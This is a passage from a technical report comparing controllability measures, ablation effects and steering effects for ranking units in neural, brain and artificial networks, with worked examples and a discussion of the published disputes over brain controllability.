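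The chain 1 → 2 → 3 shows how the two rankings can differ. Its two connections start at different units and end at different units, so both belong to the matching and unit 1 is the only driver node. Deleting unit 1 leaves 2 → 3, which still needs one driver node, now unit 2. Deleting unit 2 leaves units 1 and 3 unconnected, so both must be driver nodes.

| Unit | In the smallest driver set? | Driver nodes needed after removal (1 before) | Control centrality |
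|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 (neutral) | 3 |
| 2 | No | 2 (indispensable) | 2 |
| 3 | No | 1 (neutral) | 1 |

The last column gives a third measure, which Liu and Barabási call control centrality. A unit's control centrality is the rank that Kalman's matrix has, for almost all weights, when the signal enters only at that unit. It measures how far the unit can drive the network, given the network's connections but not their particular weights. In a network without loops, it depends only on the unit's layer.

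Unit 1 is neutral because the driver count assumes that the experimenter may move the signal elsewhere. The same assumption makes the hub of a star neutral, although every outer unit loses its only source of input when the hub is deleted. Control loss, as this report defines it, is stricter because it keeps the inputs and outputs fixed. If the signal can enter only at unit 1 and the output is unit 3, deleting either unit 1 or unit 2 reduces the number of controllable outputs from one to zero. An animal cannot relocate its touch receptors after an injury, so the fixed-input calculation is the fairer comparison with ablation.

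Engineers also delete nodes cumulatively. In *High-order Knowledge Based Network Controllability Robustness Prediction*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the number of driver nodes by the number of nodes left after each deletion. Simulating the deletions is slow for large networks, so they train a neural network to predict the curve of this ratio. The curve describes the resilience of a whole network under a given order of deletion, so it can't rank individual units without further analysis.

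### Weights, signs and ties

Structural controllability theory assumes that every weight can vary independently of the others. In a network of 100 units, each connected to all the rest in both directions, the theory requires only one driver node, because a ring through all the units is a perfect matching. But if all the weights are equal, an exact test based on the eigenvalues of A gives 99 driver nodes, because identical units respond identically. Convolutional networks violate the independence assumption because they apply the same weights at every position in an image.

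Electrical connections between neurons also break this assumption. Current passes directly from cell to cell and tends to make the cells' voltages more alike. Yan and colleagues represented each electrical connection as two independent connections, one in each direction. Towlson and colleagues now suspect that this overstates how much of the real worm is controllable.

Structural rankings also ignore the signs of the weights, so changing a connection from excitatory to inhibitory does not affect them. This is useful for the worm, where biologists mostly do not know which connections between neurons excite and which inhibit. But the rankings ignore the strength of connections too. In the invented network at the start of this report, unit *c* had the only positive control loss, although it fed its output at a tenth of the strength of the others. And if every unit in a layer connects to every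 unit in the layers before and after, all the units in that layer have the same wiring, so no structural measure can tell them apart.

The number of driver nodes in a network is fixed, but usually more than one set of units can fill that role, so the list from a single matching depends partly on the order in which the algorithm examined the units. Mengiste and colleagues therefore relabelled each network at random and repeated their calculations 50 times. Control loss has a similar ambiguity, because the wiring determines how many outputs lose independent control but often not which ones. Towlson and colleagues go through the alternative solutions and give each muscle a probability of being affected.

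### The dispute over self-connections

The most serious objection is that Liu, Slotine and Barabási's model lets a unit hold its activity forever without input, unless the unit has a connection to itself. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) make this point in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. Real neurons return to a baseline. Including this in the model adds a term −pᵢxᵢ to the rate of change of unit *i*, where pᵢ is the rate at which its activity decays. Mathematically, the term is a connection from the unit to itself.

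The *n* self-connections form a maximum matching, because no two share a unit. So N_D = 1 whatever the network's wiring. To prove this, Cowan and colleagues connect one signal to every unit, set all connections between units to zero and give every unit a different decay rate. That system is controllable, and by Lin's theorem so is almost any other choice of weights for the same wiring. They also show that a network with no decay and no self-connections cannot return to rest after a disturbance, because the eigenvalues of A then add up to zero.

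The fork shows what decay changes. If units 2 and 3 decay at rates p₂ and p₃, the determinant of Kalman's matrix is

b³a₂₁a₃₁(p₂ − p₃)

which is zero only if the rates are equal. If they differ at all, a well-timed sequence of pulses can leave the two units at any pair of activities. Cowan and colleagues do not believe that one signal could control a real network in practice. They regard the conclusion as a reason to doubt the method, and recommend asking how close a system is to being uncontrollable.

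Towlson and colleagues reply that the result requires the same signal to enter every unit directly, whereas a touch reaches only a few of the worm's sensory neurons. The first proof does require this, but in the second proof in the same paper, the signal enters only a smallest set of units from which paths lead to all the others. The objection they are answering therefore still applies if the touch receptors have paths to every muscle.

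A better reply is that decay rates are not free and independent. If every unit decays at the same rate, A becomes A + wI, where *w* is a number and I is the identity matrix. The column (A + wI)B is AB plus a multiple of B, and each later column likewise changes only by multiples of earlier ones, so the rank is the same as without decay. Liu and Barabási describe how, as the share of units with a self-connection of one particular weight grows, the number of driver nodes falls until half the units have it, then climbs back to its original value when all of them do.

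Yan and colleagues proved that their method remains valid for the worm if all neurons share one decay rate and all muscles share another. Towlson and colleagues concede that a different rate for every cell would be more realistic, and that nobody had explored this case. Cowan and colleagues' second proof seems to imply that every muscle the receptors can reach would then be independently controllable. Yan and colleagues report that the receptors can still reach all the muscles after any single class of neurons is deleted, so control loss would be zero for every class if each cell had its own rate.

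The worm rankings therefore depend on treating similar cells as identical. This is a defensible approximation, because separating two units with nearly equal decay rates would take inputs too large or too precise to occur. But the wiring diagram doesn't show how different the rates must be before the approximation fails.

### Networks of leaky-ReLU units

Sun, Ching and colleagues (2026), in *On the Observability and Controllability of Leaky-ReLU Networks*, apply similar reasoning to a nonlinear artificial network. A leaky-ReLU unit sums its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or a fixed fraction of the total if it is negative. Each unit's next activity depends only on the units that feed it, so decay creates no hidden self-connection. The experimenter controls the network by overwriting the activity of chosen control nodes at every step.

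Let *n* be the number of units and K the largest number of outgoing connections from any unit. Let *s* be the number of groups of mutually reachable units that receive nothing from outside the group. The number of control nodes needed is then at most

s + ⌊(K − 1)(n − s)/K⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Some networks need that many, while others need only one. For 100 units with up to ten outgoing connections each and *s* = 1, the worst case is 90, so the possible range is very wide. The result limits how many control nodes a network needs and does not rank its units.

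The proof works because, for any desired output, a leaky-ReLU has exactly one input that produces it. In the fork, the experimenter calculates the value unit 1 must have so that unit 3 reaches its target one step later, and then sets units 1 and 2 directly. The same bounds hold for any activation function with this property. They do not carry over to tanh, a common activation function, because its output always lies between −1 and 1, so no input can bring a unit to an activity of 2.

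## How units are ranked by the energy that control takes

A network can be controllable in principle but require an input too large for anyone to supply. Suppose unit 1 feeds unit 2 at strength 0.1, and each unit's activity equals the input it received one time step earlier. A signal into unit 1 can bring the pair to any state, so one driver node is enough. But to raise unit 2 to an activity of 1, the experimenter has to raise unit 1 to 10.

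Control theorists measure the size of an input by its energy, the sum of its squared values over time. This is a mathematical quantity, not physical energy. Raising unit 1 to an activity of 1 takes an energy of 1, and raising unit 2 to the same level takes 100. In a chain of 13 units with the same connection strength, one driver node can still control the whole chain, but raising the last unit to 1 takes an energy of 10²⁴.

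### The controllability Gramian

The controllability Gramian, W, summarises these costs in one matrix. For a linear network that moves in steps, x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), it is

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + (A²B)(A²B)ᵀ + …

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. B, AB and A²B are the same columns as in Kalman's test, and they describe how a pulse spreads through the network step by step. Kalman's test depends only on how many of them are independent, whereas the Gramian also depends on their size. The sum is finite as long as activity dies away without input. With unlimited time, the least energy that takes the network from rest to a state x* is

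E = x*ᵀW⁻¹x*

In the two-unit network, B is (1, 0), AB is (0, 0.1) and all later terms are zero. W therefore has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its inverse has 1 and 100, and

E = x₁² + 100x₂²

which matches the costs above. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, describes the geometry: the states within reach of one unit of energy fill an ellipsoid. Here its half-widths are 1 and 0.1. If the ellipsoid is completely flat in some direction, W has no inverse, and no amount of energy will move the network that way.

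The Gramian also shows how different two decay rates must be before one signal can separate two units, which the wiring diagram could not show. Take the fork again, with unit 1 feeding units 2 and 3 at strength 1. Let units 2 and 3 keep fractions *p* and *q* of their activity from one step to the next. The determinant of the Gramian for these two units is

(p − q)² / [(1 − p²)(1 − q²)(1 − pq)²]

and the energy needed to push them apart grows as this shrinks. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, bringing both units to 1 takes an energy of about 1, but bringing one to 1 and the other to −1 takes about 203. With *q* = 0.49 the second figure is about 17,200. Ten times less difference in decay costs nearly a hundred times more energy. Structural controllability counts two independent outputs in both cases, and whether an animal could use the second depends on how large a signal its neurons can carry.

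Kim, Soffer and colleagues (2017), in *Topological Principles of Control in Dynamical Network Systems*, found the same effect with many driver nodes. They derived a formula for the energy by keeping only the connections from driver nodes to other nodes. Moving nodes to different states takes a lot of energy when they receive nearly the same mix of driver signals. In maps of the fly (49 regions), mouse (112) and human (116) brain, the formula's median error was below about 5% when more than 60% of the regions were drivers and the connections were not too strong.

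Deleting a connection can reduce the energy that control takes. Suppose one driver feeds two targets at strength 1, and a second driver feeds them at 1 and 0.9. To bring the targets to 1 and −1, the drivers must supply −19 and 20, which takes an energy of 761 (the sum of the squares). Without the connection of strength 0.9, they need only −1 and 2, and the energy falls to 5. Kim and colleagues used their formula to choose single connections whose removal lowers the control energy of a brain network. Ablating such a connection could still ruin whatever the network was computing.

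### Average and modal controllability

Gu and colleagues applied these ideas to the human brain in *Controllability of structural brain networks* (2015). Their units are brain regions, and the connections are the nerve-fibre bundles between regions, as estimated by diffusion imaging. They scored each region for average, modal and boundary controllability. The later dispute was about the first two, which both concern how far a region can drive the rest of the network. Neither measures drivability or control loss.

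A unit's average controllability is the trace of W (the sum of its diagonal entries) when only that unit receives input. This equals the squared activity that a single pulse into the unit produces, summed over all units and all later steps. Average controllability is therefore similar to a steering effect, except that it measures the effect on the whole network instead of on a chosen output.

The trace of W⁻¹ would fit the name better, since it is proportional to the average energy needed to reach a state. The 2016 study *Developmental increases in white matter network controllability support a growing diversity of brain dynamics* explains why researchers use the trace of W instead. The Gramians of brain networks are so close to having no inverse that computers cannot calculate the trace of W⁻¹ accurately. But the trace of W can be nearly equal for units that differ greatly in what they can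 control. In the two-unit network, it is 1.01 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2, yet a signal into unit 1 can bring the network to any state, while a signal into unit 2 cannot affect unit 1.

Modal controllability concerns states that are hard to reach. A mode is a pattern of activity that keeps its shape and is multiplied by a fixed factor λ at every step. If λ is near 1 or −1 the pattern lasts, and if λ is near 0 it vanishes almost at once, which makes it hard to build up. The modal controllability of unit *i* is

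φᵢ = Σⱼ (1 − λⱼ²)vᵢⱼ²

where vᵢⱼ is the size of unit *i*'s part in mode *j*. A unit scores high if it takes part mostly in fast-decaying modes.

Consider three units in a row, with the middle one connected to each end, in both directions, at strength 0.5. The scores are these:

| Unit | Average controllability | Modal controllability | Can a signal here reach every state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either end | 1.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
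| Middle | 2 | 0.5 | No |

The middle unit has the highest average controllability because its pulses produce the most activity. But it sends the same signal to both ends, as in the fork, so it can't control them independently. High average controllability therefore indicates a large response but doesn't guarantee full control.

The two scores also rank the units in opposite orders here, and there is a simple reason to expect this in general. Diffusion imaging cannot show which way a connection runs, so researchers treat every connection as equally strong in both directions. For a symmetric matrix without self-connections, the modal formula reduces to

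φᵢ = 1 − Σₖ aᵢₖ²

which is one minus the sum of the unit's squared connection weights. Average controllability is 1 plus the same sum, plus further terms for longer routes through the network. When the weights are small, the longer routes contribute little, and the two scores are nearly mirror images. *Benchmarking measures of network controllability on canonical graph models*, a comparison published in 2017, does describe them as tending to be anti-correlated across the nodes of a network.

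Modal controllability therefore reflects only a unit's own connections. It can differ from total connection strength because squaring gives extra weight to strong connections. One connection of 0.4 lowers the score by 0.16, while four connections of 0.1 lower it by 0.04.

The same name can refer to different quantities in different papers. The 2017 comparison defines average controllability as the trace of W⁻¹, so a higher number means that control takes more energy. *Controllability Analysis of Functional Brain Networks* (2020) defines it as the square root of the trace of W, and defines modal controllability as the inverse of the network's greatest amplification of any sine-wave input. A reader has to check which formula produced each ranking before comparing them.

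The rankings can also depend on how finely researchers divide the brain. *A new perspective on brain stimulation interventions* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 148 people with aphasia (language loss) after a stroke and 26 stroke patients without it. The researchers fitted the connection weights to recordings of brain activity instead of taking them from diffusion imaging, and divided the cortex into 100 or 400 regions. Average and modal controllability were negatively correlated in every patient group, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.55 for 100 regions and between −0.21 and −0.37 for 400.

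The relation between average controllability and degree, or how connected a region is, was much less stable. With 100 regions, average controllability rose with degree in three of the four types of aphasia, but with 400 regions it fell. Dong and colleagues suggest that the many negative weights in the larger fitted networks may be responsible. Modal controllability fell with degree at both resolutions, which is consistent with its use of squared weights, because squaring removes the sign. If hubs rank high on one map of the cortex but low on a finer one, it is doubtful that average controllability can reliably show where to place a stimulator.

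### The dispute over brain controllability

Gu and colleagues concluded that a single region could, in theory, control the whole brain, because the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian was greater than zero for each region. Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* that the reported value was 2.5 × 10⁻²³, with a standard deviation of 4.8 × 10⁻²³. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The inverse of this eigenvalue is the energy needed in the most difficult direction, so even if the value were exact, control would take an energy of around 10²³.

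Tu and colleagues then analysed four public datasets with 66 to 264 regions each. They added driver regions one by one until a computer could invert the Gramian. In a dataset of 110 regions this took 29 to 31 drivers, whether they started with the most central regions, the least central or a random selection. When they shuffled the connections at random, average controllability still rose with connection strength and modal controllability still fell. They concluded that the brain's particular wiring plays no special role in either relation.

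Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett published a reply in 2019, and the critics, Suweis, Tu and colleagues, answered the same year in *Brain Controllability*. According to that answer, the reply attributed the confusion to numerical calculations, which work poorly when Gramians are nearly singular. The reply also cited a different method that had shown a particular brain network to be controllable from a particular region, and presented simulations in which brain networks and random networks had clearly different controllability profiles.

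Suweis and colleagues accept that the other method may be suitable for testing control from one region. They object that nobody had applied it to every region in every dataset, although Gu and colleagues had scored every region. They attribute the conflicting simulation results to the choice of weights. Tu and colleagues had kept the brain's own weights and rearranged the connections, while the simulations in the reply used new weights drawn from an estimated distribution. In the critics' simulations of 100-node networks, three kinds of random wiring had different profiles under one distribution of weights but indistinguishable profiles under another.

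They also argue that only practical controllability matters to anyone who wants to stimulate a brain. An input large enough to control the whole brain from one region would push activity far from the operating point, where the linear model's predictions no longer apply. So even a proof that the linear network is controllable from one region would be little evidence that the brain is.

The critics have the better case, at least for modal controllability, when they argue that the scores add nothing to connection strength. The formula above holds for any symmetric network, brain or random, so comparing a brain with random networks of any kind could not reveal a contribution from the wider wiring. Average controllability does depend on longer routes, but Suweis and colleagues report that both scores correlate almost perfectly with degree. They recommend that researchers who link controllability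 to behaviour include simpler network measures in the same analysis. If one of these measures is the sum of squared weights, modal controllability will explain nothing further.

This criticism does not apply to every measure of control. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* (2023) replaces control of the full network state with a lower-dimensional problem, and reports important drivers in the visual and dorsal attention systems that connection strength alone would not identify. This is a necessary first step, but an intervention is still needed to show that these regions are critical.

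### Sharing the input among units

Scoring one unit at a time causes much of the numerical trouble, because one input can barely move a large network in most directions. Sato and Terasaki avoided this with the controllability score, which allows every unit its own input and asks how best to divide the effort. Let Wᵢ be the Gramian when only unit *i* receives input, and pᵢ the share of the effort that goes to it. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The combined Gramian is

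W(p) = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + … + pₙWₙ

A unit's score is its share. In one version of the score, the shares are those that maximize the volume of the reachable ellipsoid. In the other, they are those that minimize the average energy, the trace of W(p)⁻¹.

In the network where unit 1 feeds unit 2, the two units get nearly equal shares of the effort when the connection strength is 0.1, because unit 1 has little effect on unit 2. At a strength of 0.5, unit 1's share is 0.67 by the volume criterion and 0.62 by the energy criterion. Each share measures how far a unit can drive the network when the other units also receive input.

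Sato extends the method to chosen targets. The candidate inputs and the target outputs can be different sets of units, and the calculation uses only the part of the Gramian that concerns the targets, CWCᵀ. Restricting the targets can change the shares completely. If unit 2 is the only target in the example above, all the effort should go directly to it, and unit 1's score falls from 0.67 to zero. Two divisions of the effort can be equally good, which would make the scores ambiguous. Sato proves that when the inputs and targets are the same units, the best division is unique for almost every length of the control period.

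A unit can score zero and still be indispensable. Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 form a chain with connections of strength 2, and unit 3 is the only target. A pulse of size 1 into unit 1, 2 or 3 produces a squared response in unit 3 of 16, 4 or 1 respectively, so all the effort should go to unit 1. Unit 2 therefore scores zero, but removing it cuts the only route from unit 1 to unit 3. The middle unit of the earlier chain was likewise indispensable without being a driver node.

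### Removing hubs from human connectomes

*Persistent Homology Broadens the Controllable Subspace in Human Structural Connectomes* (Sale, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026) combined control energy with simulated ablation. The study used connection maps from 70 healthy adults, each divided at three resolutions (68, 114 and 219 regions). It chose driver regions in two ways, by total connection strength and by cycle participation, which measures how often a region appears in loops of connections that persist across a wide range of strength thresholds.

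In the intact networks, the two kinds of driver set differed in average energy by about 0.25% or less, but they differed more for particular targets. With 68 regions, the loop-based drivers needed 10% less energy to activate the occipital (mainly visual) regions, but 8.8% more to activate a set of association regions. Each method worked best for targets in the parts of the cortex where it tended to place its drivers.

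Sale and colleagues then deleted the 5, 10 or 15 most strongly connected regions. They chose the top one, two, three or five remaining regions on each ranking as drivers and compared what those drivers could control before and after the deletion. This is similar to control loss in that the inputs stay fixed, but it measures energy and the spread of control instead of counting controllable outputs.

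The effective rank of the Gramian was used to measure how evenly control was spread across directions. It is 1 if all control lies in one direction and equals the number of regions if control is equally easy in every direction. After the three sizes of hub deletion, effective rank fell by an average of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.25 for the strength-based drivers, but rose by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.11 for the loop-based drivers. The effect of losing the hubs therefore depended on where the inputs entered, although the changes in average energy were indistinguishable between the two groups.

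The energy result is less informative than it looks, because average energy differed little between driver sets. When Sale and colleagues sampled sets containing about 5% of the regions, 96% of the sets in the 68-region networks came within 5% of the lowest energy found, as did more than 99.99% in the 219-region networks. This is probably due in part to the method. To keep the calculation stable, they set a minimum of 10⁻⁵ for the eigenvalues of the Gramian, so a direction that the drivers can barely reach adds at most 100,000 to the total energy. With few drivers, most directions are likely to be close to that limit whichever regions receive the input. They report that the sets still differed little under other limits and other versions of the Gramian, but any such limit tends to even out the totals.

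The limit also complicates the comparison before and after deletion. Removing 15 regions removes 15 directions from the sum, so the total energy can fall even if the remaining regions have become harder to control. Sale and colleagues also recalculated the decay rate after each deletion, using the largest eigenvalue of the damaged network. Deleting regions cannot raise this eigenvalue and usually lowers it, so activity in the surviving regions decays more slowly in the damaged model than in the intact one. In a living brain, losing a hub would not reset the decay rate everywhere else. Some of the change in the spread of control may come from this recalculation and not from the missing hubs.

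The study only partly compares ablation with control. It measures how deleting hubs changes the reach of other regions, but it does not measure behaviour, symptoms or recorded brain activity, so it cannot show whether the deleted hubs were critical to anything a person does. It also deletes hubs in groups, strongest first, so it gives no ablation ranking of single regions to compare with their controllability scores. Sale and colleagues call the simulation a proof of principle, because real injuries mainly damage the fibres between regions and the brain reorganises afterwards. They propose testing next whether the spread of control predicts people's cognitive abilities or resilience to injury.

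## When the two rankings agree

In a linear network, a unit's ablation effect equals its steering effect multiplied by its drivability and divided by its response to itself. This formula shows when ablation and steering must rank units the same way and what makes their rankings differ, but control loss follows a separate rule.

The derivation is this report's own and needs only a standard matrix identity, which *The Local Ledoit-Péché Law* (Latimer and Robinson, 2023) proves in a few lines.

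### The product formula

When the inputs to the network dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with outputs y = Cx, are constant and every activity has settled, the state is x = RBu, where R = (−A)⁻¹. For inputs that oscillate, R becomes (sI − A)⁻¹, where *s* stands for the frequency, and the argument holds at each frequency separately. The entry of R in row *j* and column *i* is the total change in unit *j*, through every route from *i*, when an extra signal of 1 enters unit *i*.

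The column eᵢ has 1 in place *i* and 0 everywhere else. The steering effect of unit *i* is CReᵢ, and its drivability is eᵢᵀRB. The diagonal entry Rᵢᵢ is the unit's self-response, which is how much its own activity rises when a signal of 1 enters it. Feedback loops that return the signal to the unit increase this number.

Now clamp unit *i* at zero. Holding it there has the same effect as injecting whatever extra signal cancels its activity. Since a signal of 1 raises the activity by Rᵢᵢ, cancelling an activity of xᵢ takes a signal of −xᵢ/Rᵢᵢ, and this changes the output by −xᵢ/Rᵢᵢ times the steering effect. The activity xᵢ is itself the drivability times the inputs. Clamping therefore subtracts

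(CReᵢ)(eᵢᵀRB) / Rᵢᵢ

from the network's input-output map, or in words,

ablation effect = steering effect × drivability / self-response

With several inputs and outputs, the steering effect is a list with one number per output, and the drivability is a list with one number per input. The formula still holds for the sizes of these lists if size means the square root of the sum of squares. In the invented network from the start of this report, every unit has a self-response of 1. The ablation effect is 2 × 1 = 2 for unit *a* and 2 × 0 = 0 for the idle unit *d*.

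The formula describes setting a unit's activity xᵢ to zero. If the activity is set to some other value *v*, xᵢ in the formula becomes xᵢ − v. The effect of mean ablation therefore depends on how much a unit's activity varies around its mean.

Economists reached the same mathematics through a different problem. In *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) looked for the "key player" in a network, the person whose removal would most reduce a group's total activity, such as crime. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for network aggregative games*, come closest to ablation in a neural network. They derive the product formula for the effect of holding one person's opinion fixed, which an authority in their example can do to limit the spread of a rumour. They also prove that when all influences are positive, holding one opinion fixed can weaken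 the total response to a shock but never reverse it. With inhibitory connections, removing a unit may raise the output, so a ranking has to use the absolute value of the change.

*Influence and Connectivity in Networks* (Sun, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) explains the formula by counting walks, which are routes through a network that may visit the same unit more than once. Removing a unit destroys every walk that passes through it. Each of these walks can be split into one that arrives at the unit and one that leaves it, so the formula multiplies drivability by steering effect. But a walk that visits the unit three times can be split at any of the three visits, so multiplication counts it three times. Dividing by the self-response corrects this overcounting.

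### What has to be equal across units

If the ratio of drivability to self-response is the same for every unit, the ablation effect is a fixed multiple of the steering effect, so ablation and steering rank the units in the same order. If the ratio of steering effect to self-response is the same for every unit, ablation ranks the units in the same order as drivability. Equal ratios are sufficient but not necessary. Ablation and steering also agree if units with larger steering effects have larger ratios of drivability to self-response.

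Self-response does not affect the comparison in a network without loops whose units all decay at the same rate, because a signal never returns to the unit it entered. This applies to a single pass through a language model, where each layer feeds only later ones. A brain has many loops, so self-response can matter a good deal there.

An example is the network that Ballester and colleagues analyse, which consists of two fully connected groups of five units and a bridge unit connected to two members of each group. Every unit settles at 1 plus a fraction *a* of the sum of its neighbours' activities, and the outcome is the total activity of all eleven units. Connections are equally strong in both directions, and every unit has equal weight as an input and as an output. A unit's steering effect therefore equals its drivability, and its ablation effect is the square of its steering effect divided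 by its self-response.

| Unit | Steering effect, *a* = 0.1 | Ablation effect, *a* = 0.1 | Steering effect, *a* = 0.2 | Self-response, *a* = 0.2 | Ablation effect, *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 41.67 |
| Group member connected to the bridge | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 2.08 | 40.33 |
| Other group member | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 1.85 | 32.67 |

The members next to the bridge rank first for both steering and ablation when connections are weak, but with stronger connections they lead only for steering, and the bridge has the largest ablation effect. A signal injected into a group member travels around the group and returns, which amplifies it. The member's ordinary activity already includes this amplification, so cancelling that activity takes an injected signal smaller than the activity itself.

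*Structural Interventions in Networks* (2021) describes an extreme case, a network in which all nodes have the same centrality, and so the same total steering effect and drivability. A steering experiment would rank them all equal. Their ablation effects still differ, and only self-response determines that ranking. Removing the node with the smallest self-response has the largest effect.

Parise and Ozdaglar note that the two rankings coincide in a symmetric network with no loops. Strictly speaking, such a network hardly exists, because a connection that runs both ways is already a loop, but it is a reasonable approximation when the connections are weak. A researcher can also remove self-response from the comparison by overwriting the unit's activity in the steering experiment with a value that is higher by a fixed amount, instead of injecting a fixed signal. The steering effect is then already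 divided by the self-response, so only differences in drivability can make the rankings differ.

Those differences can be large. Parise and Ozdaglar found that in a directed network without loops, when influence carries far, the people at the start have the largest steering effect because the most routes start from them. But they never have a large ablation effect, because almost no influence reaches them for the clamp to block.

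### A network in which the orders are reversed

Suppose one input, set to 1, feeds three units, and all three feed one output. Each unit passes on what it receives, so its incoming weight is its drivability and its outgoing weight is its steering effect.

| Unit | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight (steering effect) | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
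| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Ablation ranks the units 1, 3, 2, and steering ranks them 2, 3, 1. These orders are opposite, even though the network is linear and has no loops or backups. Steering unit 2 affects the output most, but the unit contributes little to the output when the network runs normally.

The ablation order here matches drivability because the incoming weights vary by a factor of 20 and the outgoing weights only by a factor of 5. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and make this precise. Let σₛ and σ_d be the standard deviations, across units, of the logarithms of steering effect and drivability, and let *r* be the correlation between these logarithms. If self-response is the same for all units, the correlation between log ablation effect and log steering effect is

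(σₛ + rσ_d) / √(σₛ² + σ_d² + 2rσₛσ_d)

If drivability and steering effect vary equally and independently, the correlation is 0.71. If drivability varies twice as much as steering effect, it falls to 0.45. It becomes negative only when drivability varies more than steering effect and strongly driven units tend to have weak outgoing connections. A linear network with no special structure should therefore show moderate agreement, so a correlation of 0.7 between the rankings wouldn't be evidence that a network is organised so that its most-used units are also the most effective for steering it.

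The effect of steering by a fixed signal also depends on how a unit's weights are scaled. Doubling unit 1's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged for every input. The effect of ablating the unit to zero also stays the same, but the steering effect halves. The same holds for a leaky-ReLU unit. In such networks, a steering ranking therefore partly reflects the scale at which training happened to leave each unit.

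The remedy is to match the injected signal to each unit's usual activity. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which steers learned features in a language model, sets the size of each injected signal by the feature's peak activation, which it calls a conventional heuristic. In the three-unit network, injecting a signal equal to each unit's usual activity changes the output by 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same amounts as ablating them. With this scaling, both criteria rank the units of a linear network without loops in the same order, so any disagreement in a network without loops points to nonlinearity.

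*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, uses a related scheme that multiplies a feature's activity by a number α. Setting α to 0 ablates the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. In a linear network, all values of α other than 1 give the same ranking. Multiplication cannot affect an inactive feature, but adding a signal can activate it, so ablation and fixed-signal steering disagree most about inactive units. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a robust explanation of a feature connects what produces its activity with what that activity does downstream, which amounts to measuring both factors in the product.

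### What nonlinearity adds

Consider two units, both at an activity of 1, and three ways in which an output might combine them.

| Output | Now | After removing one unit | After raising one unit to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When two units each have an activation of 1 and the output is their sum, ablation and steering give the same answer. If the output is instead the larger of the two activations, removing either unit changes nothing, because the other is still at 1, but raising either changes the output. If the output is the smaller of the two, removing either unit reduces it to 0, and raising either has no effect. A researcher who only ablates would therefore call both units useless when the output is the larger activation and vital when it is the smaller, while one who only steers would conclude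 the opposite. Shapley values don't distinguish these two cases, since they assign each unit half the output in both.

The effect of ablating a unit depends on how the output changes as the unit's activity falls from its current value, while the effect of steering depends on how the output changes as the activity rises. If the output is linear in the activity, the two slopes are equal. Steering has the larger effect if the output changes faster as activity rises, and ablation has the larger effect if the output levels off.

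When an output saturates, removing a unit can change it much more than raising the unit's activity does. If a unit with an activity of 3 feeds an output through tanh, whose value never exceeds 1, removing the unit lowers the output from 0.995 to zero, while raising its activity by 1 adds only 0.004. A threshold can have the opposite effect. If the output stays at zero until a unit's activity exceeds 2, and the unit is at 1.5, removing it changes nothing, but raising its activity by 1 produces an output of 0.5.

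If the curve is smooth, lowering a unit by 1% and raising it by 1% change the output by nearly the same amount, so small ablations and small steering changes agree. But neither predicts the effect of removing the unit completely. Below the threshold, neither changes the output, and in the saturated case both fail to identify a unit whose removal would eliminate the output.

Saturation can also affect the unit being ranked. Drivability can then mean either how active the inputs make the unit or how much its activity changes when the inputs change slightly, two quantities that are the same in a linear network. A tanh unit with a total input of 3 has an activity of 0.995, but the slope of its response is only 0.01. Clamping it to zero removes nearly everything a tanh unit can contribute, although it is almost undrivable as measured by the slope.

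In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025) linearises a trained network around one input and gives each neuron two scores. The first is the neuron's squared sensitivity to small changes in the input. The second, which measures observability (how much a system's internal state shows in its outputs), is the output's squared sensitivity to the neuron. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the product of the two scores is the square of the ablation effect in the linearised network. For neurons in earlier layers, the product is always zero because Moon counts only direct connections to the output. Balanced truncation, which Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) use to shrink models in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, also combines controllability and observability.

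Moon illustrates the method on very small networks. When neurons in these networks saturate, their controllability (here called drivability) falls, and the dominant pattern of activity shifts to other neurons. This fits the product formula. A slope-based score predicts the effects of mean ablation around the chosen input better than those of zero ablation.

Thresholds in a recurrent network can cause cascades, which no linear formula predicts. For example, ten units might form a ring in which each stays active only while both its neighbours are active. Removing any one of them silences the other nine in turn, though each has only two connections, and giving an active unit more input has no effect. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) makes the same point about people who take an action only if enough of their neighbours do. A seemingly peripheral person can be the key player if their withdrawal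 sets off a large cascade.

### Which kinds of redundancy separate the rankings

Redundancy lowers ablation effects, but whether it also lowers steering effects depends on how the compensation works. Suppose a unit with an activity of 1 adds 1 to the output directly and also excites a second unit that subtracts 0.9. Removing the first unit lowers the output by 0.1, and injecting an extra signal of 1 into it raises the output by 0.1. The compensation reduces both effects equally because the steering effect includes the path through the second unit. If most self-repair in language models takes this form, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, it shouldn't by itself change the order of the two rankings. But a backup that stays off until the main unit is inactive reduces only the effect of ablation, since steering the main unit upwards doesn't trigger the backup.

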